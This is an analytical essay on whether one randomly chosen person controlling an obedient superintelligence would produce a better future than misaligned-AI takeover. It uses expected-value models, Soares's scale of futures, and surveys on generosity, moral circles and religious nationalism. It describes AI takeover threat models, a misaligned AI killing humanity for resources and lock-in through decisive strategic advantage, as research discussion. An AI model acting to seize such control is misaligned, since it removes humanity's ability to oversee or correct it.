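# Whether a future ruled by one ordinary human with superintelligence would be acceptable

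## What exactly is being compared?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals people intend. Much of the field's worry is about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and science. Such a system might obey nobody, a government, or a single person. Several alignment researchers think that even a superintelligence controlled solely by one ordinary human, picked at random, would lead to a better future than one whose goals have nothing to do with human goals. People who discuss this idea often imagine different rulers and AIs and use different standards for a good future, so their answers differ.

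### The basic terms

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals directly. They train it until its behaviour looks right, and it may acquire goals that fit the training but lead it to behave differently afterwards. These goals may still resemble human ones. In the extreme case they are alien, meaning that fulfilling them would produce little or nothing that humans value. The standard example is an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, which stand for any simple pattern of matter that training happened to favour. Such an AI could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the land, energy and matter they live on. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not step in to halt development.

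Intent alignment means that an AI tries to do what its operator wants. It doesn't restrict the operator's aims, so the same superintelligence could end malaria under one operator and run a secret police under another.

Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want after ideal reflection, which includes learning more, thinking longer and hearing the arguments. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, gives a simple example. A friend asks for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the fridge. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, proposed doing something similar for all living people at once. A superintelligence would work out what they would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the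 arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would then act on the wishes they shared, such as not being turned into paperclips, and leave alone anything they still disagreed about, such as pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate everyone's wishes is partly an answer to builders tempted to keep a superintelligence for themselves. Such a builder might reason that every choice of goal is selfish, so "I might as well declare myself God-Emperor of the Universe". The reply on Arbital is that this builder is being a jerk, and that extrapolating everyone's wishes is about the least jerkish thing a builder could do. One person ends up ruling if intent alignment works, only that person gives the orders, and they do not hand the decision to everyone else.

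### How one person could come to hold all the power

Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A superintelligence that obeyed one person could do their work, so their refusal would no longer constrain the ruler. It might even develop medicine that prevents old age from ending the ruler's time in power.

Sole control also requires that no rival have an equal system. The usual argument for how this could happen is that a developer with a lead of a few months uses its AI to help build a better one, so the lead grows. Eventually the leader can sabotage the other projects or develop every new weapon first, and nobody can catch up. Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from the research group Forethought, includes the case of one person who gains it through a single-handed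 coup. If the advantage lasts, the result is lock-in, a state in which nobody can displace the ruler or the ruler's values any longer.

None of these steps is certain. Two great powers might keep pace with each other, and better technology helps defenders as well as attackers. People can also act to prevent the outcome. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting what even senior executives can access, and getting military AI from more than one provider. Anyone who compares a human ruler with a misaligned AI assumes secure sole control despite these doubts and asks what would follow.

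### Two claims

Suppose a lottery picks one person from all living adults, and that person receives sole, secure control of a superintelligence that obeys them. This person is the random ruler. On the comparative claim, the random ruler's future is better in expectation than the future of an AI with alien goals. "In expectation" means that one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Writing V for the value of the future, the claim is

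E[V | random ruler] > E[V | AI with alien goals].

If an empty universe counts as zero, a universe of paperclips is worth close to zero too, because it contains almost nothing that humans value. The claim then becomes that a random ruler's future is, on average, better than an empty universe. This is a weak claim. If the best possible future is worth 100, a ruler whose future was worth only 2 would still satisfy it.

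Calling a random ruler's future acceptable goes further. It means that the future would be good enough, or justifiable to the people who live in it. Whether it is good enough depends on how much value it holds, but whether it is justifiable depends on the terms on which people live, however much value there is in total.

Any future good enough to accept is better than a universe of paperclips, but a future can be better than that and still not be good enough. Suppose the lottery picks a retired bus driver. She orders her superintelligence to end disease and poverty, and it does. She also dislikes quarrels, so she bans political parties, closes the newspapers that criticise her, permits no religion except her own and lets nobody leave for another star. Eight billion people live long and comfortable lives, but neither they nor their descendants can ever remove her or force her to change her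 mind. Her rule is far better than an AI that kills everyone, but many people would still call it unacceptable, including some who were quite happy under it.

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) makes a similar distinction between two ways of improving the long-run future. He writes that most effort so far has gone into avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as extinction or takeover by a misaligned AI, and he wants more to go into making the future great if we survive. A random ruler could keep the future's value above zero but also prevent it from becoming great.

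### Who has made the claim

Most of the open support comes from LessWrong, a web forum where much of the alignment debate takes place. In one thread, a participant worried that without good governance, the world would have to trust the lead researcher at some AI company to turn down near-infinite power. Another commenter replied that the researcher would probably take the power and that things would turn out "okay to great". This commenter thought that giving "one random person near infinite power" would work out "way better than intuition suggests". Here the commenter is predicting how good the ruler's future would be, without comparing it to a future under misaligned AI, so the remark is closer to the acceptability claim than to the comparative one.

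The comparative claim appears in a comment on Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. The commenter, who had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, recalled that the question was a common topic there. The commenter said people on LessWrong had also considered it and had concluded that "yeah probably human takeover is better than AI takeover in expectation". This is one person's memory of conversations, so it is decent evidence that some people held the view but weak evidence that anyone had worked it out carefully. The comment is also about takeover, and someone who takes over is not a randomly chosen person. Davidson leans the other way and would rather see the AI in charge.

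Another participant in the same discussion found it "kind of embarrassing" how little thought the community had given to the matter. In their view, people ask what it would take for the future to go really well, conclude that it probably involves humans controlling AI, and then easily assume that human control is good. But someone deciding whether to work on alignment needs to compare the average world under human control with the average world under AI control, rather than consider only the best case under human control.

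### Choices that change the answer

How the ruler came to power matters a great deal, because a lottery draws from all adults, while a coup draws only from the few who would attempt one. Davidson compares the average human who would actually seize power with the average AI that would, and he expects the humans in that group to be much worse than people in general. Most tyrants in the historical record seized power, so their record is weaker evidence about how a schoolteacher or a farmer chosen by lottery would rule.

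Even with a fair lottery the average person does not rule. One particular person does, and a few terrible ones can outweigh many good ones. A note added to Arbital in 2023 credits the point to Thomas Cederborg, who raised it about a bargaining scheme in which each party's fallback is a random chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people would sincerely prefer to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Let the other 99% all create heaven, worth 1. The expected value of the draw is then

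0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than an empty universe. The comparative claim would be false although 99 rulers in 100 made heaven. More generally, if a share p of people would make a hell k times as bad as heaven is good, the expectation stays positive only while p is below 1/(1 + k). The 1% and the 100 are illustrations, and nobody has measured either. They do show that the claim cannot rest on the decency of most people. It also needs an estimate of how rare the worst people are and how much harm they would do.

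The comparison also depends on which AI would rule instead. If the AI had wholly alien goals, the human would only have to do better than roughly zero. But developers might fail by a smaller margin and produce an AI that takes control yet cares somewhat about human welfare, honesty or keeping people alive. One commenter under Davidson's essay argued that such cases deserve extra weight. Alignment work makes a difference mainly where success and failure are close, so the useful comparison is between worlds that only just solved the problem and worlds that only just failed to, and an AI that was nearly aligned is more likely to have kept some human values. If such an AI achieved 5 points out of 100 and a random human ruler achieved 2, the AI would be the better ruler.

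The verdict also depends on what one counts. Some people care most about those now alive, and others about the whole reachable universe, which contains billions of galaxies and could support vastly more lives than the Earth. If a ruler makes everyone on Earth healthy and free but leaves every other star unused, the outcome is close to the best possible for the people now alive. As a use of the reachable universe, it is hardly better than turning everything into paperclips, since all the good is on one planet. If a ruler instead lets the present population die out and fills the galaxies with flourishing new beings, the outcome is close to the best possible use of the universe, but for the people now alive it is hardly better than paperclips.

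Commenters on Davidson's essay also disagreed about how dictatorship compares with extinction. One suggested that a dictator who killed most people and kept the rest powerless would be, ethically, not much different from extinction. Another replied that the two are extremely different because survivors may one day reach a better world. History supports this reply, since regimes do fall, but the argument is much weaker under lock-in, where recovery requires the ruler's consent.

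### A scale for grading futures

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleague Rob Bensinger set out a scale that makes such comparisons less vague. Bensinger supplied many of the divisions and asked Soares how likely each grade was in various scenarios. The right-hand column below gives Soares's odds for the scenario in which humans never build superintelligence or greatly amplify their own minds, and no aliens or alien-built AI overrun them.

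| Grade | Standard | Odds for unaided humans |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 10 |
| Weak utopia | Short of that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 50 |
| Pretty good | Short of that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 2 |
| Conscious meh | Short of that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 |
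| Unconscious meh | As above, with little or no conscious experience | 5 |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1 |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 |

The scale measures how well the reachable universe is used. A ruler who perfected the Earth but ignored the stars would therefore score in the "meh" range, though few of that ruler's subjects would rate their world that way.

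Soares expected misaligned AI to produce "a wasteland of molecular squiggles" by default ("squiggles" is his preferred name for paperclips). That outcome counts as unconscious meh on the scale. He thought it about 90% likely that fewer than one in a hundred random superintelligent AIs would be conscious. He gave strong dystopia a probability of less than half a percent in every scenario, including misaligned AI. He called his figures rough and unstable, and he gave them before language-model assistants were widely used.

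Soares compared four scenarios: humanity with a superintelligence aimed at what people would ideally want, humanity without superintelligence, a random alien species with superintelligence, and misaligned AI. None has a single human ruler. The alien scenario is the closest, because there too one party's values shape everything. Soares guessed that a random alien species would do better than a misaligned AI, since evolution is more likely than AI training to produce values that overlap with ours. Any human shares more with other humans than an alien species would, so his ranking gives the comparative claim some support. The support is indirect because he was imagining the considered wishes of a whole species, while a random ruler may simply act on what one person wants at the moment. He also saw that overlap can be dangerous, since a mind that cares about conscious experience can create far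 worse things than squiggles. He guessed that overlap helps on balance, but he held that guess loosely.

Soares's odds for unaided humans put the chance of weak utopia or better at 60 in 73, about 82%. But his optimism depended on groups always being able to leave and try another way of living when the old one fails. Under a random ruler, people could do this only if the ruler let them. Without that freedom, Soares saw "a big chance of falling into a dark attractor" and staying there, and he listed a stable totalitarian regime among the ways humanity might permanently cripple itself.

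## Would an ordinary ruler spend anything on other people?

People who are optimistic about a random ruler usually argue that generosity would cost the ruler almost nothing. Most people today give away little of what they own because they would have to go without something. A person who controlled every reachable star could make everyone on Earth rich without noticing the expense, so even someone with very little goodwill might do it.

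According to the argument, most human wants other than food, shelter and health involve other living people, as company, lovers, rivals or an audience. A ruler who let everyone die could not satisfy those wants. Wants that concern only oneself also saturate, meaning that beyond some point more resources add almost nothing to one's satisfaction. For example, a person who owns many palaces can still sleep in only one bed at a time. Past that point, the ruler would lose almost nothing by giving the surplus away, so even slight goodwill would be enough to produce enormous gifts.

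Bensinger, who helped Soares draw up the scale of futures, has applied this reasoning to himself. He thinks the universe holds so much that his selfish desires would "get saturated almost immediately", leaving the rest for the welfare of other minds. But he was predicting the result of extrapolating his own wishes, and he is hardly typical of people chosen by lottery, since he thinks about the welfare of distant minds for a living.

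In 2026 a commenter on LessWrong extended the argument to people of no special virtue, reasoning that a ruler could tell an obedient superintelligence to make the world better for people and then pick from the options it offered. The commenter concluded that the ruler's goodness need only be "just above zero", so anybody more inclined to help than to harm would be good enough. The commenter considered history a poor guide because even the most powerful rulers of the past had to worry about losing power and dying fairly soon. Davidson accepts a version of this point in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, although he fears human rulers more than AI ones. He notes that nasty people are often nasty because it gets them something, and a ruler with secure power and material abundance has less to gain by mistreating anyone.

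A superintelligence would also reduce the effort that generosity takes. A billionaire who wants to help strangers today has to find projects that work and hire people to run them, while a ruler could simply order the superintelligence to help. But giving people the power to refuse the ruler's orders, or to remove the ruler, would still mean giving up control, and no amount of extra resources makes up for that. The argument is therefore about material generosity, and it bears more directly on whether a random ruler would be preferable to a misaligned AI than on whether the ruler's subjects could accept their position.

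### Dividing the stars

A small model makes "slight goodwill" more precise. Suppose the ruler owns R = 10^20 stars, roughly the number in several billion galaxies with tens of billions of stars each. The ruler keeps s stars and gives the remaining R − s to everyone else. The ruler chooses s by putting a weight of w = 0.001 on other people and 0.999 on their own satisfaction.

Suppose that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources, both for the ruler's own wants and for the ruler's concern about others. The ruler then chooses s to maximise

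(1 − w) ln(s) + w ln(R − s).

At the best division, the ruler gains nothing by moving one more star in either direction, so (1 − w)/s = w/(R − s), which gives R − s = wR. Other people therefore get a share w of the stars, which is 10^17 stars, or about 12.5 million for each of 8 billion people.

A logarithm rises by the same amount each time the resources double, so going from one star to two pleases this ruler as much as going from a billion to two billion. The ruler always wants more, but wants each additional star less than the one before. Concern for other people follows the same curve, so the ruler mainly wants them not to be badly off and cares less about further gifts once they are comfortable. The weight on this concern is small enough to make the ruler a miser. A person with $100,000 in savings and the same weight would pay about $69 to double the wealth of everyone else on Earth.

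Now let the ruler's care for others be linear, so that each extra star for them counts as much as the last. The ruler maximises

(1 − w) ln(s) + w(R − s),

and the best choice is s = (1 − w)/w = 999. The ruler keeps 999 stars whether R is a million or 10^20, and everything else goes to other people. (The star is an arbitrary unit here. If w weighed galaxies instead, the ruler would keep 999 galaxies, which is still a tiny part of the total.) This ruler thinks the billionth flourishing solar system is worth just as much as the first, and would probably want new people to live in it, since 8 billion could hardly use so much room. Some philosophers do think like this. Most people's concern for others probably grows much more slowly than the number of lives at stake, so the logarithm is the safer guess for someone drawn by lot.

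Selfish wants could be linear too. The table gives the outcome for each combination, with w = 0.001 throughout.

| Ruler's own wants | Ruler's care for others | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 10^17 stars |
| Logarithmic | Linear | All but 999 stars |
| Linear | Logarithmic | About a thousandth of one star |
| Linear | Linear | Nothing |

A thousandth of the Sun's output is some twenty billion times the power that humanity uses now, so people could live very well on it. However, that row of the table is fragile, because assuming logarithmic care comes close to assuming that the ruler will leave something for others. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a ruler with logarithmic care would find it infinitely bad to leave others with nothing, no matter how small w is.

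Writing the ruler's care as ln(1 + R − s) removes the infinity. A ruler with linear wants who gives that care a weight of w = 0.001 then gives away nothing. A ruler with logarithmic wants gives something away whenever w is greater than 1/(R + 1), about 10^−20, and at w = 0.001 gives away almost exactly 10^17 stars. So the commenter's "just above zero" fairly describes how much the ruler must care if the ruler's selfish wants level off, but slight goodwill may achieve nothing if they don't.

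The future in this model is better than a universe of paperclips by both standards, but it scores very differently on them. For people now alive, 12.5 million stars each is about as much as anyone could ask for. Together, though, those stars are only one in a thousand. If the ruler does nothing of value with the rest, then as a use of the universe this future is worth perhaps 0.1 on a scale where the best possible one is worth 100.

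### Do selfish wants run out?

A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* called it "more or less a myth" that people satisfy their basic needs and then move on to altruism. People keep adding to what they consider basic. Two hundred years ago nobody would have called air conditioning a necessity, and a billionaire today may consider staff to clean the mansion a necessity. People in rich countries have long had enough to eat, yet most of them keep striving for more and share little of it with strangers. The commenter suggested that human satisfaction is logarithmic in wealth, so each additional dollar adds less satisfaction but always adds some.

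The objection that people always want more describes many people reasonably well, but it is weaker than it seems, because the logarithmic ruler in the model also always wants more and still gives away 10^17 stars. The fact that rich people give little to strangers adds little support, since a billionaire who gave them a thousandth of a fortune would be doing what w = 0.001 predicts. The objection does count against Bensinger's hope that a ruler would take a little and leave nearly everything for others, because a ruler who always wants more and has ordinary concern for other people keeps 99.9% of the stars.

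To study whether people have unlimited wants, Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would need for their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and respondents were told to ignore how hard the money would be to get, according to the researchers' article *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, published by CUSP, a research centre on sustainable prosperity. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Fewer than a quarter of all respondents chose the top figure, which would have made them the richest person in the world at the time.

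Economists answered that the survey had overlooked existing papers by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, which they said showed that new wants always replace old ones. Those papers were based on a large American study that ran from 1975 to 1991. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno examined the full data on 11,865 people and objected that the earlier work had relied on highly selective subsets of it.

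The behavior of lottery winners also suggests that the appetite for money weakens as people get richer. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used administrative records to follow American winners. For every extra dollar of unearned income, households earned about 50 cents less from work and paid about 10 cents less tax on their earnings, which left 60 cents for extra consumption. People who wanted unlimited wealth would hardly choose to earn less after a windfall. Still, the winners consumed more, so they had plenty of wants left at that level of wealth.

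This doesn't settle how a ruler of 10^20 stars would feel. People who say that $10 million would be enough are thinking of things money buys today, such as houses and an early retirement, not a cure for ageing or a private planet. The survey also found that between 8% and 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get, so a lottery would fairly often pick one of them. Bain and Bongiorno report that these people tended to be younger, live in cities and value power, success and independence.

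The wish to go on living is the hardest case for the claim that selfish wants saturate. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter argued that people rarely have strong preferences about what happens in other galaxies. On this view, the worst places under a bad dictator would be those the dictator sees in person, and most of the universe would do quite well because it is too far away to bother with. Another participant found this obviously wrong, because people have political opinions, some of them ugly, about how everyone should live, and because a selfish ruler would also have a use for distant matter. The universe will eventually run out of usable energy (heat death), and whoever has stored the most energy can delay this the longest. The participant therefore expected such a ruler to send out self-replicating probes and turn all reachable matter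 into an energy reserve.

If each star gives the ruler the same extra length of life, and the ruler values every extra year equally, selfish wants are linear and the generous results no longer hold. This is possible, but ordinary people don't seem to value their lives this way. Most people smoke, drive too fast or put off seeing a doctor, and they discount even the next thirty years of their lives. A ruler who thought like that would not starve eight billion people to add another trillion years to a life that was already unimaginably long. But a superintelligence would make the trade easy to carry out, and a ruler who casually told it "keep me alive as long as possible" might get the probes without ever having weighed the harm to everyone else.

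### Would AI companions replace people?

A ruler might also keep people around out of need. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* observed that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want is for other humans to feel and behave in certain ways toward them. The commenter guessed that imitations supplied by an AI would not satisfy these desires.

The commenter who had called satisfied needs a myth disagreed, arguing that a silicon mind is no less real than a flesh one and that "simulation" is the wrong word for what it offers. The commenter added that developers could train an AI to be funnier, braver, friendlier or more attractive than any human, which would give an uncaring dictator good reason to replace human companions with artificial ones. The other participant conceded that this might be right and saw hints of it in how people already use chatbots,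 but guessed that the need for emotional support from humans is so strong that most people would choose humans if they could.

People's current use of AI doesn't tell us what a ruler would do if they could have as much human or AI company as they liked. More than a billion people now use AI systems, and some plainly enjoy the company, but they also have human friends and families or could look for them. The ruler's choice may depend partly on what they want from company. An AI could supply good conversation. But someone who wants to be loved by their own daughter, or forgiven by a particular old friend, wants something from one individual that a more charming substitute can't provide. A ruler could also ask the superintelligence to remove their need for company, though it is hard to see why an ordinary person would want that.

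Even if nothing can replace humans as company, a ruler's need for them protects very few people. A ruler with a family, a few hundred friends and a city full of admirers has about as much company as anyone can use, which leaves nearly eight billion others with no role in the ruler's social life. A ruler could also need people and still treat them badly. The participant who defended the need for humans admitted that it might take the form of wanting "everyone cowering in fear". Giving to other people would also work against a ruler's wish to stand above them.

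So the argument for generosity has to rest mainly on the ruler's goodwill, with a little added support from the ruler's need for company. A ruler who preferred AI companions would lose one reason to keep humans alive, but would gain little reason to get rid of them. Even a faint reluctance to kill people would normally be enough for the ruler to leave humanity the Sun and its planets, since that would mean giving up only one star in 10^20.

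### What people do with sudden wealth

The same commenter doubted that the goodwill exists, arguing that much apparent altruism requires little or no sacrifice. On this view, people say they care about others and vote for candidates who promise to help the poor because doing so is easy, but they make real sacrifices much less often. The commenter concluded that humanity is "a cooperative species, but not necessarily an altruistic one".

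If people are kind whenever it requires no sacrifice, they are the sort of rulers the argument needs, because a ruler would give up almost nothing by being kind. This objection works only if people say kind things to impress others, since a ruler who depends on nobody has no reason to do that. Evidence on what people do with windfalls is useful here, particularly when nobody they know is watching.

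What people say they would give is a poor guide to what they would actually give, because saying it commits them to nothing. In a British poll by the Charities Aid Foundation, only 15% of respondents disagreed that lottery winners should use some of the money to help those less fortunate, and 37% said they would like to set up a charity with their own winnings. Real winners do give, but often to family and friends. The Independent reported on an older survey in which 83% of British winners had given money to their families. Of these, two-thirds had given to siblings, 57% to their children and 51% to their parents. Men had given money to three friends on average, and women to one.

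In a more controlled test, a pair of wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, recipients spent an average of over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. The researchers asked half of them to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. The two groups gave similar amounts, although the researchers had predicted that the public group would be more generous. This is decent evidence that people aren't generous only for show, although the private group still knew that researchers would see their spending.

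The setting probably encouraged giving. Big Think reports that the team recruited participants through TED's social media channels and required them to spend all the money within three months. People who follow TED and volunteer for a "mystery" experiment may be more generous than average. The deadline, which a ruler would not face, also ruled out saving, which is what many people would do with $10,000. Participants who ran out of things to buy for themselves had little reason not to spend the rest on others.

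Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, tested how giving changes as the sum grows. They told students at a Spanish university that they might win a lottery prize, and asked what fraction of it they would give to charity. The students had to commit before learning whether they had won, and they did not know the odds. Each student considered one of three prizes, the largest worth about a month's pay for someone their age.

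| Prize | Average gift | Share of prize | Students giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | €2.40 | 48% | 21% |
| €100 | €26.19 | 26% | 35% |
| €1,000 | €219.88 | 22% | 18% |

The share of students who gave away the whole prize fell as the stakes rose, to only 2% of those playing for €1,000. About one in ten split the money equally at every prize level.

These figures offer a rough check on the model. If the students' own wants and their care for others were both logarithmic, and they thought only about the prize, they would give the same share whatever its size. The share actually fell by almost half between €5 and €100, then barely changed. Linear care fits much worse, because students would then have kept a fixed sum and given away everything above it, but they kept about €74 of the €100 and €780 of the €1,000. An ordinary ruler would therefore probably be more like the person who gives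 others a modest share than the one who keeps 999 stars.

The share people give might keep shrinking as their wealth grows. It fell by about a sixth between €100 and €1,000, though the drop was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. If it kept falling by a sixth with each tenfold increase in wealth, it would reach 0.6% after twenty more increases and 0.1% after thirty. Such a long extrapolation from students and small prizes deserves little trust, but it shows that a slowly shrinking share of a growing fortune can still be a huge gift. The argument would fail if the amount given stopped growing at some level of wealth, and no experiment has used sums nearly large enough to test this.

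A ruler might be more generous than these students, because €220 matters to a student, while a ruler wouldn't notice what they gave up. But a ruler might be less generous for other reasons. The students were promising a share of a prize they might never win, which is easier than handing it over afterwards. They also had a charity in front of them and a researcher asking the question, whereas a ruler might never get round to thinking about people in distant countries. Nearly a fifth of those playing for €1,000 gave nothing, but people who won't part with a week's pay may still have some goodwill, so that fraction doesn't measure how many people have none.

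The evidence is weakest on gifts to strangers. Of the $6,400 that the average recipient spent on others in the $10,000 experiment, only about a quarter went to charity, and the British winners gave mostly to siblings, children and parents. Those choices are sensible when money is limited. A ruler could give every relative a galaxy and still have almost everything left, so a preference for family need not leave strangers with nothing. But it does mean that a weight of 0.001 on "other people" could apply only to, say, forty people the ruler knows.

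## Who would be left out by a parochial or vain ruler?

Parochialism is care that stops at one's family, nation, faith or species. A ruler who cares about only forty people is an extreme case. More goodwill would not help outsiders, because it would go to the same forty people. Goodwill does not rule out strong conviction or vanity either. A ruler with strong convictions may care about everyone and therefore make them all live the way the ruler thinks is right. A vain ruler may be fond of people but still want their admiration, or want them to have less than the ruler does.

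### How far ordinary concern extends

Psychologists use the term "moral circle" for the set of beings a person cares about morally. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale to measure the circle's size. Respondents place 30 entities, ranging from relatives to villains, animals and plants, on a drawing of concentric circles. An entity scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 at the fringes of concern and 0 outside, so totals run from 0 to 90. According to The Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, people tend to put family and friends at the centre, followed by members of their own group, members of other groups, highly sentient animals, the environment, less sentient animals and finally plants.

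*Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) reports results on the scale from 6,665 people at 41 universities. The average score was 45.93, or about 1.5 points per entity, which is halfway between the fringes and the outer circle. Only about 4% of the variation was between countries, so in a lottery, who won would matter much more than which country they came from. The sample doesn't represent the world's adults well, though, because the average respondent was under 22 and richer countries were overrepresented. The total score also doesn't show whom a person leaves out, since someone who loves forests and despises criminals can get the same score as someone with the opposite feelings.

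Decisions about money give a better idea of how much people value strangers. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports nationally representative surveys of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000 between two other people who were equally well-off. Some questions paired a stranger from the respondent's own country with someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. Another paired a compatriot with a stranger from anywhere in the world. On average, respondents gave the closer person about 63%. About 27% of respondents split the money equally, and 6% always gave the closer person everything.

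If care for each person is logarithmic, as in the earlier model of a ruler dividing the stars, these splits show how much weight people put on outsiders. Someone who gives a compatriot 63% and a foreigner 37% values the foreigner about 0.6 times as much as the compatriot. Suppose a ruler from a country of 80 million people divides 10^17 stars among humanity using those weights. Each compatriot gets about 21 million stars and each foreigner about 12 million. If a foreigner counted only a quarter as much as a compatriot, each foreigner would still get about 12 million, because compatriots are just 1% of humanity and even quadruple shares for them use up little of the total.

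Ordinary favouritism therefore does outsiders little harm when there is so much to share, but a ruler who gave them no weight at all would harm them. The 6% of respondents who gave everything to the closer person may put no weight on strangers, although someone who would give a brother all of $1,000 might still give a stranger one star in a billion. On the other hand, the strangers in these questions were anonymous, and a respondent who would split the money with an unknown foreigner might feel differently about a member of a group they hate.

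Telling such a ruler to be moral would probably change little. When Cappelen and colleagues asked half the respondents to do what they thought was morally right, the average share for the closer person fell by only 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that many people who favour those closer to them think they should.

Nonhuman beings could fare much worse than foreigners. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers what would happen if engineers gave an AI something like human social instincts. He thinks people have inborn ways of detecting other people by their faces, gaits, speech and soft touch. These reliably make us care about relatives and not about bacteria, but people disagree about cases in between, such as flies. An AI with similar instincts might be indifferent to beings that matter, or spend resources on the "welfare" of teddy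 bears.

A human ruler has these instincts and could make the same mistakes. If conscious minds could run on computers, the ruler might ignore billions of them that had no face or voice, yet dote on a charming animated character that felt nothing. Byrnes adds that people decide whom to sympathise with partly by what feels better, so a ruler who profited from the work of digital minds would have a motive not to notice their suffering. He also thinks most people want animals to live well when it requires no sacrifice from them. A ruler could easily arrange this, but only if it occurred to them to do so.

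### Making others live rightly

A random draw would quite often pick someone who wants religion to shape the law. *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* (Silver, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 55,000 people in three dozen countries, conducted in early 2024. It defines religious nationalists as people who belong to their country's historically predominant religion and hold four views: that belonging to it is very important to being truly part of the nation, that it is very important for the national leader to share their religious beliefs, that the religion's sacred text should influence the law, and that the text should prevail if it conflicts with the will of the people. Fewer than 1% of adults in Germany and Sweden held all four views, compared with 6% in the United States and 46% in Indonesia.

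A random ruler's view on whether a sacred text should prevail over the will of the people when the two conflict matters most here, because nobody can outvote the ruler. Pew Research Center's *Should religious texts influence national laws?* reports that 77% of adults in Bangladesh thought the Quran should prevail. In Turkey only 17% did, while 23% put the will of the people first and most of the rest wanted the Quran to have little or no influence on the law. Majorities in most middle-income countries wanted the local sacred text to have at least a fair amount of influence on the law, whereas at least half of adults in Australia, Canada, Germany, France and several other rich countries wanted it to have none. Most of the world's adults live in middle-income countries, so a random ruler would probably come from one, although the researchers did not survey China.

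These attitudes can also shift within a few years. Christian Daily's *More Americans say religion is gaining influence* reports that 17% of Americans want the government to declare Christianity the official religion, up from 13% in 2024. Unlike politicians, a ruler under lock-in would not have to respond to such changes.

Someone can want scripture to shape the law without wanting to punish unbelievers. A respondent might be thinking of public holidays or help for the poor. Many people also value the freedom to disagree. In Pew Research Center's *Importance of press freedom, free speech and freedom on the internet*, a median of 59% across 35 countries said it is very important that people can say what they want without censorship.

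*Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports on surveys in 33 countries commissioned by The Future of Free Speech, a research group. Support for free speech was high in the abstract, but lower and more divided for statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own religion, defend homosexual relationships or insult the national flag. A ruler with typical views might sincerely promise free speech and then forbid whatever they found most offensive. In a democracy, people who want to ban different things often block one another, but a random ruler could impose their own bans on everyone.

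Some people want far worse than censorship. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, of whom 1,084 met the inclusion criteria. The researchers asked whether respondents would, if they could, create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. To screen out careless answers, they counted only those who said yes, separately chose "forever" as the right length of extreme punishment, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. These people made up between 7% and 11% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 16% and 23% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

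These figures probably overstate what people would do. Online samples are not representative, many participants contradicted themselves, and clicking an answer is very different from ordering that a real person be hurt. But a ruler would only need to give the order, so it is worth working out what would happen if the respondents meant their answers.

The earlier example of a ruler who makes a hell for everyone else is too harsh for this case, because these respondents would condemn only some people. Let p be the share of rulers who would do this and f the fraction of humanity they would condemn on average. If everybody else lives in heaven, and heaven and hell are worth 1 and −k per person as before, the expected value of the draw is

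1 − pf(1 + k).

With k = 100 again, if 7% of rulers would create such a hell, the expected value stays positive as long as they condemn fewer than about 14% of people. If 23% would, the limit is about 4%. More than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or higher. So even if people mean what they say, the comparative claim may still hold, though not by a comforting margin. The acceptability claim is much harder to defend, since condemning 1% of people would put 80 million in hell.

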